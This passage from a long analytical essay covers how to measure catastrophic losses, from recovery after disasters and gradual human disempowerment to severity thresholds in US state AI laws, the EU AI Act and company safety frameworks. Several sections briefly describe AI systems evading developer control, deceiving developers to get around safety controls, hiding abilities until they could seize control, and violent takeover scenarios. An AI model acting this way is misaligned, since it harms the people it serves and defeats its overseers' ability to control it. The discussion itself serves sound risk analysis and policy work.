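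The other reason is the lack of precedents. Beckstead estimates that the Black Death killed 17% to 45% of the world's population, while the 1918 influenza pandemic and the two World Wars each killed 5% or less. He compares humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who has hardly ever seen one, and who couldn't be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

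Beckstead also describes ways a disaster could do lasting damage. Innovative science is concentrated in a few regions, so progress could stall for decades or longer if a disaster struck them hardest. During the delay, another catastrophe might drive humanity extinct, or people might use up the fossil fuels they would need to industrialise again. A disaster could also weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones, and a dictatorship might then use advanced technology to make its power permanent.

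A disaster might also improve humanity's prospects, by serving as a warning or by slowing dangerous technology while people became wiser. Beckstead considers these benefits smaller than the dangers. He notes that people often cite the 1918 pandemic as a reason to prepare for new diseases, but that it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. One reader said that historians usually credit the Black Death with improving life for surviving peasants in Western Europe, because labour became scarce and wages rose. Beckstead answered that the Black Death struck before rapid progress began, so it doesn't show whether a similar disaster would interrupt that progress now.

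These arguments show that permanent damage is possible, but not whether its probability is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. In the model, B's expected loss of future lives is a trillion at 10% and a billion at 0.01%. B ranks above A only if its chance of preventing recovery is more than about 0.05%.

Even if smaller and more extreme disasters pose similar total risks, extra money might do more good when spent on one than on the other. In the comments on GiveWell's version, *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, Carl Shulman agreed with most of the argument but suggested that institutions neglect the most extreme disasters, so there may be cheap opportunities to prevent them. Beckstead replied that the smaller disasters seemed about equally neglected.

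### When the threshold for collapse is unknown

Researchers could use a death toll as a severity threshold if they knew that civilisation would always recover from catastrophes below it and never from those above it. Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, warns that such a threshold is very uncertain and may not exist. Asteroid studies often estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe through its environmental effects. But even a small asteroid could start a nuclear war if a government mistook the explosion for an attack. For policy purposes, Baum proposes treating asteroids at least 100 metres across as a potential global danger because of their environmental effects, and those at least one metre across because they could start an accidental nuclear war.

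A later article, *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2024), applies the point to definitions. Ord's definition requires the destruction of humanity's potential, meaning all the futures still open to us. Baum objects that an event that left even a tiny chance of recovery would not qualify under this definition.

His main example is 20°C of global warming. Ord notes that people could still survive the heat in some coastal and high-altitude places, and finds it hard to see how heat stress could be an existential risk. Baum replies that those places might lack good soil or suitable weather for farming, and that people might fail to adapt even if adaptation were possible.

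Part of this dispute may come from confusing a catastrophe with the risk of one. If 20°C of warming had a 1% chance of permanently ending civilisation, it would pose a 1% existential risk under Ord's definition, even though recovery was likely. Baum's objection is stronger when people leave a danger off the list because survival is possible. Leaving out Event B for that reason could be a serious mistake, because although recovery is 99% likely, the 1% chance of failure accounts for almost all of the expected loss.

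Baum also argues that uncertainty usually strengthens the case for treating something as a global catastrophic risk. Suppose the median estimate of a disaster's death toll is 80 million, and the threshold is 10% of humanity, or 800 million. If the uncertainty is lognormal, the chance of crossing the threshold is 2.3% with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude and 16% with a standard deviation of a full order of magnitude. The effect reverses when the median is above the threshold, because greater uncertainty then makes a death toll below the threshold more likely.

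### Must an existential catastrophe be permanent?

Greaves tests how much permanence matters with an imaginary case called "short-lived astronomical suffering". A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in constant torment. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants. The sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

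If 10^13 future people would each have a life worth 1, and a sadist creates another 10^13 people whose lives are each worth −1, the expected value of the future falls by 10^13. Extinction would cause the same loss, but in this case humanity recovers completely. A definition based only on the size of the loss would count the sadist's act as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves suggests requiring the loss to be permanent, to keep attention on realistic dangers, such as extinction and lasting dictatorship, which reduce value throughout the future. But "permanent" could mean two things here. If we measure the loss from today, it is permanent, because nothing that happens after 2200 can undo the suffering. The requirement excludes this case only if we measure from 2200 onwards, because the future from then on is as good as it would have been without the sadist.

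Requiring permanence makes the term more informative but less general, and it shouldn't change how bad we consider an event. The sadist's act is as bad as extinction whatever we call it. A permanent loss can also be fairly small. If an event made each of 10^13 future lives 0.1% less valuable, the loss would equal 10 billion lives, which is twice the loss from event A but a thousandth of the loss from extinction.

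### The value of keeping options open

Irreversibility also matters when someone must decide whether to take a risk now or wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible choice when better information may arrive later. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value". It exists even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average result.

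Suppose a government is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. There is a 50% chance that the valley is ordinary, in which case the dam would bring a net benefit of $100 million. There is a 50% chance that the valley contains rare species so valuable that the dam would cause a net loss of $60 million. A year of research would reveal which is true, but the delay would reduce the benefit by $10 million.

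| Plan | Result if the valley is ordinary | Result if it has rare species | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $100 million | −$60 million | $20 million |
| Wait, then build only if the valley is ordinary | $90 million | 0 | $45 million |

Waiting is worth $25 million more than building now, even though building now has a positive average result. If the government could drain and restore the valley at no cost, it should build immediately, because it could undo a mistake and the average result would be $50 million. Waiting would also be pointless if the research revealed nothing.

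Waiting can also have irreversible effects, so delay isn't always the cautious choice. Greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere while governments wait for better forecasts. Baum quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1992 that the possibility of catastrophe justified expensive action on emissions as a form of insurance. The insurance argument differs from option value, since people often buy insurance because they dislike risk, but the two can support the same policy. Cutting emissions early keeps open the option of a cooler climate, although money spent on new power plants may be unrecoverable if the danger turns out to be small.

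Adding option value to the total loss as a penalty for irreversibility would count the same lives twice, because the model above already multiplies the chance of no recovery by all the lives that would be lost. Option value belongs in the comparison between acting now and waiting, where it depends on what people could learn in the meantime and whether they could still act on it.

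## Whether a scale of losses can register lost values and freedom

Some losses that would be very hard to undo might kill nobody. A world dictatorship could keep its subjects healthy. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they no longer had any say in how the world was run. A language dies out when parents stop speaking it to their children, and a civilisation can gradually stop caring about what its founders valued. If nobody dies, these losses have no magnitude on a scale of deaths, and a scale of economic losses might miss them too, because the economy could grow throughout.

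Counting something other than deaths can capture part of the loss. If a language has 100,000 speakers today and 50 in eighty years, the number of speakers falls by 3.3 orders of magnitude. But the figure is the same whether families freely switched to a language that offered better jobs or schools punished children for speaking the old one. It also doesn't measure how much the language was worth.

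### How people could lose influence without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future through ordinary competition, without any AI system planning a takeover. They start by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less visible but perhaps more important reason is that none of these systems can run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

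Companies and governments depend less on people if AI can do the work better or more cheaply. A company that has people review every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival. Each decision to delegate can be sensible for whoever makes it. But as wages shrink relative to the economy, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily than states that depend on taxing them.

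Protecting people in one area can make them weaker in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but it makes citizens dependent on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for further automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, absolute and relative. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control less and less of what happens. The table gives an invented example of relative disempowerment.

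| Measure | Before | After | Change in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $100 trillion | $10,000 trillion | Gain of 2 |
| Output that people direct | $90 trillion | $90 trillion | None |
| Share of output that people direct | 90% | 0.9% | Loss of 2 |

Someone who cares only about what people can buy would see no loss here, but Kulveit and colleagues would call this outcome an "enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody's quality of life fell. The share could also affect people's survival later, because whoever directs the other 99.1% could outbid them for things they need.

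Changes in culture can also be measured in amounts or shares. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways produce and distribute more art than ever but have little influence within modern states. If human culture grew tenfold while all culture, including what AI systems make for one another, grew ten-thousandfold, the volume of human culture would rise by one order of magnitude, but its share would fall by three.

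Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking such changes with separate indicators for each system, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of popular content created by people, and the complexity of laws. Researchers could put some of these on a logarithmic scale, but Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no external standard for judging how well a system serves people. The indicators could also be misleading, because a minister who approves every recommendation from an AI system would still count as a human decision-maker in the statistics.

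The same problem can arise for individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work no longer reflects human values. If such teams outcompete people working alone, economically and culturally important work could drift away from those values.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen. He objects that the disempowerment scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out the protests, political movements and conflicts that usually accompany major technologies. He cites the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated resistance, but they expect those who resist competitive pressure to lose out to those who don't. Jedlička's objection concerns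 how likely disempowerment is, not how to measure it. But the conflicts he describes might cause deaths, and death counts would then register some of the harm.

### Three endpoints without a common scale

A single scale may be the wrong tool if the outcomes differ in kind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define three endpoints:

- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
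- Irreversible civilisational collapse: people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and every realistic way of regaining it, even if people remain alive and prosperous.

These endpoints can overlap and can happen in any order. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject "a linear scale of damage". They describe the state of the world with separate entries for biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency, which they say need not share a scale.

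In their notation, agency runs from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence, but they stress that the numbers in between have no calibrated meaning. This is a problem for measuring losses of agency on a logarithmic scale. A fall from 0.5 to 0.05 appears to be a loss of one order of magnitude. But another analyst could square every score, which would leave 0 and 1 unchanged and keep all societies in the same order. The same fall would then be from 0.25 to 0.0025, or two orders of magnitude. Until someone can explain what it means for one society to have ten times as much agency as another, an order-of-magnitude loss of agency has no definite size.

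Measuring how much influence people have now also doesn't show whether they can regain what they have lost. Sienicki and Sienicki require separate evidence that a loss is permanent, because one that has lasted for decades may still be reversible.

They also show why an analyst who studies only large disasters could underestimate the total risk. Let *p* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and *Q* the chance of avoiding all three endpoints if it happens. The probability of reaching at least one endpoint is then

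*p* × (1 − *Q*) + the probability of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but suppose *p* is 5% and *Q* is 90%, which makes the first term 0.5%. If the second term, the chance of gradual disempowerment without a catastrophe, is 2%, the total is 2.5%. Leaving out the second term would make the risk look 0.7 orders of magnitude smaller than it is.

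Keeping the endpoints separate still requires moral judgement. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that someone must decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A government that can afford to reduce the risk of only one endpoint must also choose weights, as with any profile of several dimensions.

### Writing a question for forecasters

Lost freedom is harder to turn into a checkable forecasting question than a death toll. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project whose 22 participants disagreed about the danger from AI. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, which is 2.2 orders of magnitude lower.

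The researchers originally wanted a definition close to Ord's, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts, they still couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether that potential had been destroyed, or whether a dystopia was unrecoverable. They settled on human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that at least one of two conditions began before 2100 and lasted continuously for at least a million years:

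- world output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
- a human population below one million.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the first condition is a loss of two orders of magnitude. For a population of 8 billion, the second is a loss of 3.9 orders of magnitude. Both are measurable in principle, but confirming either would take a million years.

The definition leaves out most of the outcomes in this section. In an online discussion of the results, one reader estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. He thought the economy would probably grow enormously and that whoever was in power would keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize control violently, kill up to billions of people and leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources. Humanity's share would fall by nine orders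 of magnitude, but a forecaster who predicted no existential catastrophe would be right under the project's definition. If his estimate of a quarter is correct, forecasts that use this definition understate the risk from takeovers by about 0.6 orders of magnitude.

One of the researchers replied that the project's concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The team had also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years. The median answers were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. Each is higher than that group's forecast of existential catastrophe, as expected if some people might survive such a disaster and rebuild.

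For future questions, the reader suggested asking whether AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The researcher found this suggestion helpful, and it is closer to what worries people about disempowerment. But the answer would be harder to judge than a population figure, because it concerns what AI systems could do rather than what they have done.

### Counting whatever matters as value

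The best defense of a single scale is that the fraction of future value lost already covers all these cases, because "value" means whatever matters. If freedom matters, a dictatorship destroys value, and if languages matter, so does their disappearance. Greaves notes that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe.

The reply works by definition, but the number depends on what each person values. Suppose all governments agree to a permanent ban on settling space and creating digital minds. Humanity lives sustainably and fairly on Earth for another billion years, and 10^16 more people are born. Without the ban, the same 10^16 people would live equally good lives, but there would also be a 1% chance of 10^58 happy simulated people. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites the 10^58 figure from Bostrom. The table shows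 how five people might assess the ban.

| What the person values | Expected value without the ban | Value with the ban | Order-of-magnitude loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every happy life, simulated or not | 10^56 | 10^16 | 40 |
| Happy biological lives only | 10^16 | 10^16 | 0 |
| A fair society that lasts a long time | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally, a fair society and the freedom to choose its future | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
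| Happy biological lives, with each simulated life counting as equally bad | −10^56 | 10^16 | undefined |

All five could agree on what would happen with and without the ban, and none has made an arithmetic mistake. The first person thinks the ban is almost as bad as extinction, the second and third see no loss, and the last thinks the ban prevents a disaster.

Averaging over moral views doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an analyst is almost sure that the second person is right, but gives the first view a one-in-a-billion chance and treats a life as worth the same on both views. The average expected value is then about 10^47 without the ban and 10^16 with it, a loss of 31 orders of magnitude. Averaging the two scores instead gives 0.00000004. Cremer and Kemp observe that under proposed methods for handling moral uncertainty, the view that adds up all welfare tends to dominate once the future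 population is large.

Even people with the same values can disagree about the size of a loss in expected value, because it depends on how good they expected the future to be. Joe Carlsmith makes this point in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). If a dictatorship would be worth 0.5% of the best possible future, someone who had expected 50% would count it as a loss of two orders of magnitude, while someone who had expected 1% would count it as a loss of 0.3.

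Extinction can receive very different scores depending on one's view of it. Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last person dies comfortably a century later. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three groups of views. On an "equivalence" view, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so there might be no loss here. On a "further-loss" view, people also lose everything the future could have contained, which makes the loss infinite on a logarithmic scale. A "pro-extinctionist" would call the outcome an improvement.

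Losses are also hard to measure when a civilisation changes its values. In its account of disempowerment, *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the place where people form the values they use to govern everything else. If culture drifts, the standard for measuring losses drifts too. If people gradually stopped caring about friendship and privacy, the new society might retain 1% of the value their ancestors had hoped for, a loss of two orders of magnitude by the ancestors' standards, yet be better than any earlier society by its own.

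The ancestors' values aren't automatically the right ones. A Roman slave owner might have considered the abolition of slavery a terrible loss. But relying on the descendants' values would make any successful programme of indoctrination look harmless. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want, but think researchers can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. Such research helps in assessing practices that make people ill or miserable, but is less helpful when the two generations disagree about what welfare is.

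Defenders of the measure can fairly say that this disagreement exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. An analyst can publish the values behind a score, as others publish their weights, but can't report that an event "destroys three orders of magnitude of value" as though this were a fact like a death toll.

### Separating the science from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp think that researchers often hide such choices. They argue that the most influential work on existential risk rests on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the beliefs that we should explore ways of living beyond our present biology, that we should maximise total welfare, and that effects on the distant future often matter most. They write that, by Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that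 causes extinction.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this outlook. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey with 760 responses from a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that these figures don't show the outlook is wrong, but they argue that a small group shouldn't build its own ethics into the definition of a risk to everyone.

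More abstract definitions, such as the loss of "potential" or "expected value", appear to avoid this. Cremer and Kemp reply that researchers still have to give these terms some meaning before using them, and that readers can challenge a commitment more easily when it is explicit. They also argue that Ord's plan for humanity to reduce existential risk first and then reflect at length on its potential is circular, because we can't tell whether we have protected our potential without some idea of what it is. They concede that this matters less for dangers such as asteroids, which would remove a great many plausibly good futures at once.

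The choice of values affects which policies look safe. Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using extremely destructive technologies. Such a system could look like a clear improvement if judged by expected deaths. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state might take it over, a danger that a death count would largely miss.

They propose dividing the subject into four:

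- extinction ethics, on whether and why human extinction would be bad
- existential ethics, on which kinds of society and future are better
- catastrophic risks, on what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are
- extinction risks, on what could cause human extinction and how likely it is.

Scientists could then study the causes of extinction and collapse without first agreeing on the value of the distant future. The division would also keep journalists from reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, as they often have. His estimate also includes collapse and dystopia. Cremer and Kemp want much wider public deliberation on the moral questions.

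Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe, one that avoids words such as "good" and "value", would help much. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had suggested to her that such a definition might be useful in scientific settings, where researchers often avoid moral language. She proposes keeping the moral concept and using it to choose which events to study, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. Scientists can then analyse those events in neutral terms. In practice, this is fairly close to what Cremer and Kemp recommend.

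Greaves also points out that a descriptive definition only changes what people disagree about. Using a descriptive definition, people can agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, whereas using a definition based on value, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either kind of definition.

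She does see a possible use for more descriptive wording, which can focus attention on the cases that matter most in practice. Such wording often narrows the definition, and whoever writes it relies on their own beliefs about which cases matter. The forecasting project's thresholds for output and population, for example, contain no moral terms, but by choosing them the researchers excluded a prosperous dictatorship. Separating science from ethics therefore works best for extinction, where everyone can agree on what to count. Collapse requires a decision about which parts of civilisation are essential, and lost freedom requires even more such decisions.

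### Valuing humanity without adding up lives

Some philosophers think humanity's survival matters for reasons that have little to do with the number of future lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts the aim of increasing the number of flourishing lives with that of conserving valuable things that already exist, including humanity itself.

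Frick (2017) explores the second aim in *On the survival of humanity*. On this view, humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a great work of art might be. We respond to that value by sustaining humanity, which doesn't require creating as many people as possible. A future with 10^16 people would not necessarily be a million times better in this respect than one with 10^10.

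Samuel Scheffler's reasons begin with what people already care about. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (Scheffler, 2018), he argues that some of our strongest reasons for wanting humanity to continue come from our attachments and from a disposition to preserve what we value. Greaves, in a review of the book, sets out four kinds of reason:

- Interest: many of our projects, such as scientific research, would lose much of their point if humanity were about to end.
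- Love: many people love humanity and would be distressed by its destruction.
- Valuation: friendship, singing, jokes and other things we value would disappear with us.
- Reciprocity: future people depend on us, but the value of our lives also depends on them.

Attachments of this kind can explain losses that don't appear in a total of benefits. Suppose one language replaces another and gives its speakers equally good poetry, jokes and conversation. A measure that adds up the benefits would record no loss. Someone attached to the old language would still have lost something irreplaceable, just as the birth of another child would not console a parent who had lost one.

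Greaves thinks Scheffler exaggerates his distance from a broadly utilitarian view. She objects that the reasons of love and valuation mostly describe the fact that we care, without explaining why we should. If we should care because future people matter, the usual account already includes that reason. But this reply is less convincing in the case of the language, since the change need not lower anyone's welfare.

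An analyst could add the value of humanity itself to the welfare of future lives. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against such views because the two values will inevitably conflict in some cases. For example, if humanity could survive only through many generations of misery, its value might be a reason to continue even though the welfare of those generations was a reason to stop.

Adding a value for humanity itself also has little effect on a logarithmic scale. Suppose AI systems peacefully replace humanity, and 10^16 of them live lives as good as the human lives they replace. If humanity itself is worth as much as a trillion lives, its disappearance lowers the total by 0.01%, or 0.00004 orders of magnitude. Someone who valued only the continuation of humanity would call the same event a total loss, which is infinite on this scale.

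## Severity thresholds in AI law and company safety policies

A legislature that wants companies to prepare for catastrophes has to specify which events count. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on advanced AI that does this with numerical thresholds. These thresholds affect what AI companies must publish, when they must report an accident and which warnings from employees the law protects.

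### One definition in three states

The definition comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

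- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so an AI system could cause a trillion-dollar stock market loss without meeting the property damage threshold.

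New York and Illinois use the same definition. New York's is in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which revised the state's RAISE Act. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's is in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

In all three states, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does in response. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Roughly every three months, it must send state officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. In California, a company may not retaliate against safety staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Neither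 California's law nor New York's prohibits a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

A separate definition determines which incidents a company must report. A "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but also some smaller events. Losing control of a model counts if it causes even one injury, and so does theft of or tampering with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

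| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

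Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. California and New York impose these penalties for failures such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident, and leave liability for the harm itself to other laws.

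### Europe's definition without a death toll

The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same companies but sets no numerical threshold for severity. *Article 3* defines a "systemic risk" as one specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on those models. *Recital 110* gives examples including damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

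Providers of such models have to assess and reduce these risks, and can do so by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code lets them set their own thresholds. Each company describes and justifies its own "systemic risk tiers", names the safeguards that each tier would require, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The tiers can therefore cover harms such as election manipulation or discrimination, which have no natural death count. But two companies can set different thresholds for the same risk, and regulators then have to judge whether each company's reasons are good enough.

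A study for the Commission, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure reach. Some risks, such as those from bias, become important only when many people use a model. If a model wrongly rejects one job applicant in a thousand, it harms ten people when 10,000 apply and 100,000 when 100 million apply, though no single rejection would count as an "incident" under California law.

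The Act also defines a "serious incident", with a much lower threshold. One death is enough, as is serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment. A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights also qualifies, even if nobody suffers physical harm.

### What companies mean by severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. OpenAI (2026) still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. The newer framework defines systemic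 risk to include foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm".

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 1.6 orders of magnitude above California's for casualties and 2.3 for damage. A model that could help someone kill 500 people would pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

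Companies have to act before harm happens, so their frameworks usually rely on tests of what a model can do. If a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, for example, the company might have to improve its security before release. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report that Google DeepMind has committed to assessing abilities that could let a model "undermine human control". The definition of severe harm helps a company decide which abilities are dangerous enough to test for.

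*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

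All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" in statements about major decisions, including whether to pause development. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments exist rather than how good they are, and that a company's practice may differ from its documents.

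OpenAI's definition is more precise than most of this language, but it isn't a risk tolerance on its own because it gives no probability. Suppose two companies both define severe harm as 2,000 deaths. If one accepts a 1% yearly chance of causing it and the other accepts a one-in-a-million yearly chance, the risks they accept differ by four orders of magnitude.

Companies could reply that nobody can estimate such probabilities for AI. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that analysts can't yet list everything that might go wrong, let alone say how likely it is. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurers then estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that scatters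 radioactive caesium over Atlanta. A similar exercise for AI would give companies a better basis for setting a numerical tolerance, although it couldn't cover events that nobody has imagined.

### Eight orders of magnitude and a price per casualty

Shulman and Thornley's calculations concern catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. The three state laws apply from just over 50 casualties. The word "catastrophic" therefore covers events that differ in size by a factor of 100 million, or eight orders of magnitude. A company that prevented moderately large cyberattacks could truthfully announce that it had halved the catastrophic risk from its models, even if the risk of human extinction had not changed.

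One defence of the low threshold is that it also screens for larger dangers, since a model that can't cause 50 deaths probably can't cause five billion. This is a good reason to test for smaller harms, but the argument is weaker for a model that hides its abilities until it has a realistic chance of taking control, because such a model might not cause any smaller disasters first.

If we assume that the human and financial harms in each definition are equally bad, the definitions in the state laws and OpenAI's framework imply an exchange rate between people and money, as Bostrom and Ćirković's figures do.

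| Definition | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of SB 53 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's "severe harm", on the lowest reading | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's global catastrophe | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | $1 million |

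The rates differ by a factor of 100. The first row comes from a California Assembly summary. Legislators doubled the implied rate per person when they lowered the number of people from 100 to 50 and kept the dollar threshold the same, although they may never have thought of that rate as a price.

The rate affects which incidents qualify. If a life is worth $10 million, 51 deaths equal $510 million of damage and meet California's definition. A cyberattack that kills nobody but destroys $900 million of property does more harm by that measure, yet it doesn't meet the definition. Since the laws count a serious injury the same as a death, the implied value of a death alone is even higher. Bostrom and Ćirković's figures were only an example, so their low rate shouldn't be given much weight.

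### The case for a bright line

Lawyers call a precise threshold a bright line. Its main advantage is that a company can know in advance what the law covers. It also makes a law easier to enforce, because a court can count the casualties after a disaster, whereas expert witnesses could argue for years over whether there was a "significant impact" on a market of 450 million people. Because three states chose the same numbers, companies can also use one set of risk assessments for all three.

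Precise figures make it harder to relax a standard quietly. If a company raises its definition of severe harm from 1,000 deaths to 10,000, anyone who compares the two versions will notice, but outsiders may never find out if it keeps the word "severe" and applies it only to greater harms. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had revised their commitments to be weaker or less specific without a clear justification.

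But the threshold is clear only for harm that has already happened. Most of the duties depend on whether a future harm is "foreseeable and material", and the laws attach no probability to either word. Suppose a company's engineers estimate a one in 10,000 chance that a new model will help someone kill 1,000 people. That death toll is 20 times the threshold, but lawyers could argue about whether the risk is material. Experts may also disagree about the probability. In the forecasting project described earlier, two groups' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by 2.2 orders of magnitude.

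Precise numbers also go out of date. Under the AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that this threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might cover hundreds within a few years. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the law doesn't require it to review the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Inflation will gradually lower the real value of the dollar figure. A loss of $1 billion in 2011 was equivalent to about $1.4 billion by 2025.

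### Harms that never reach the line

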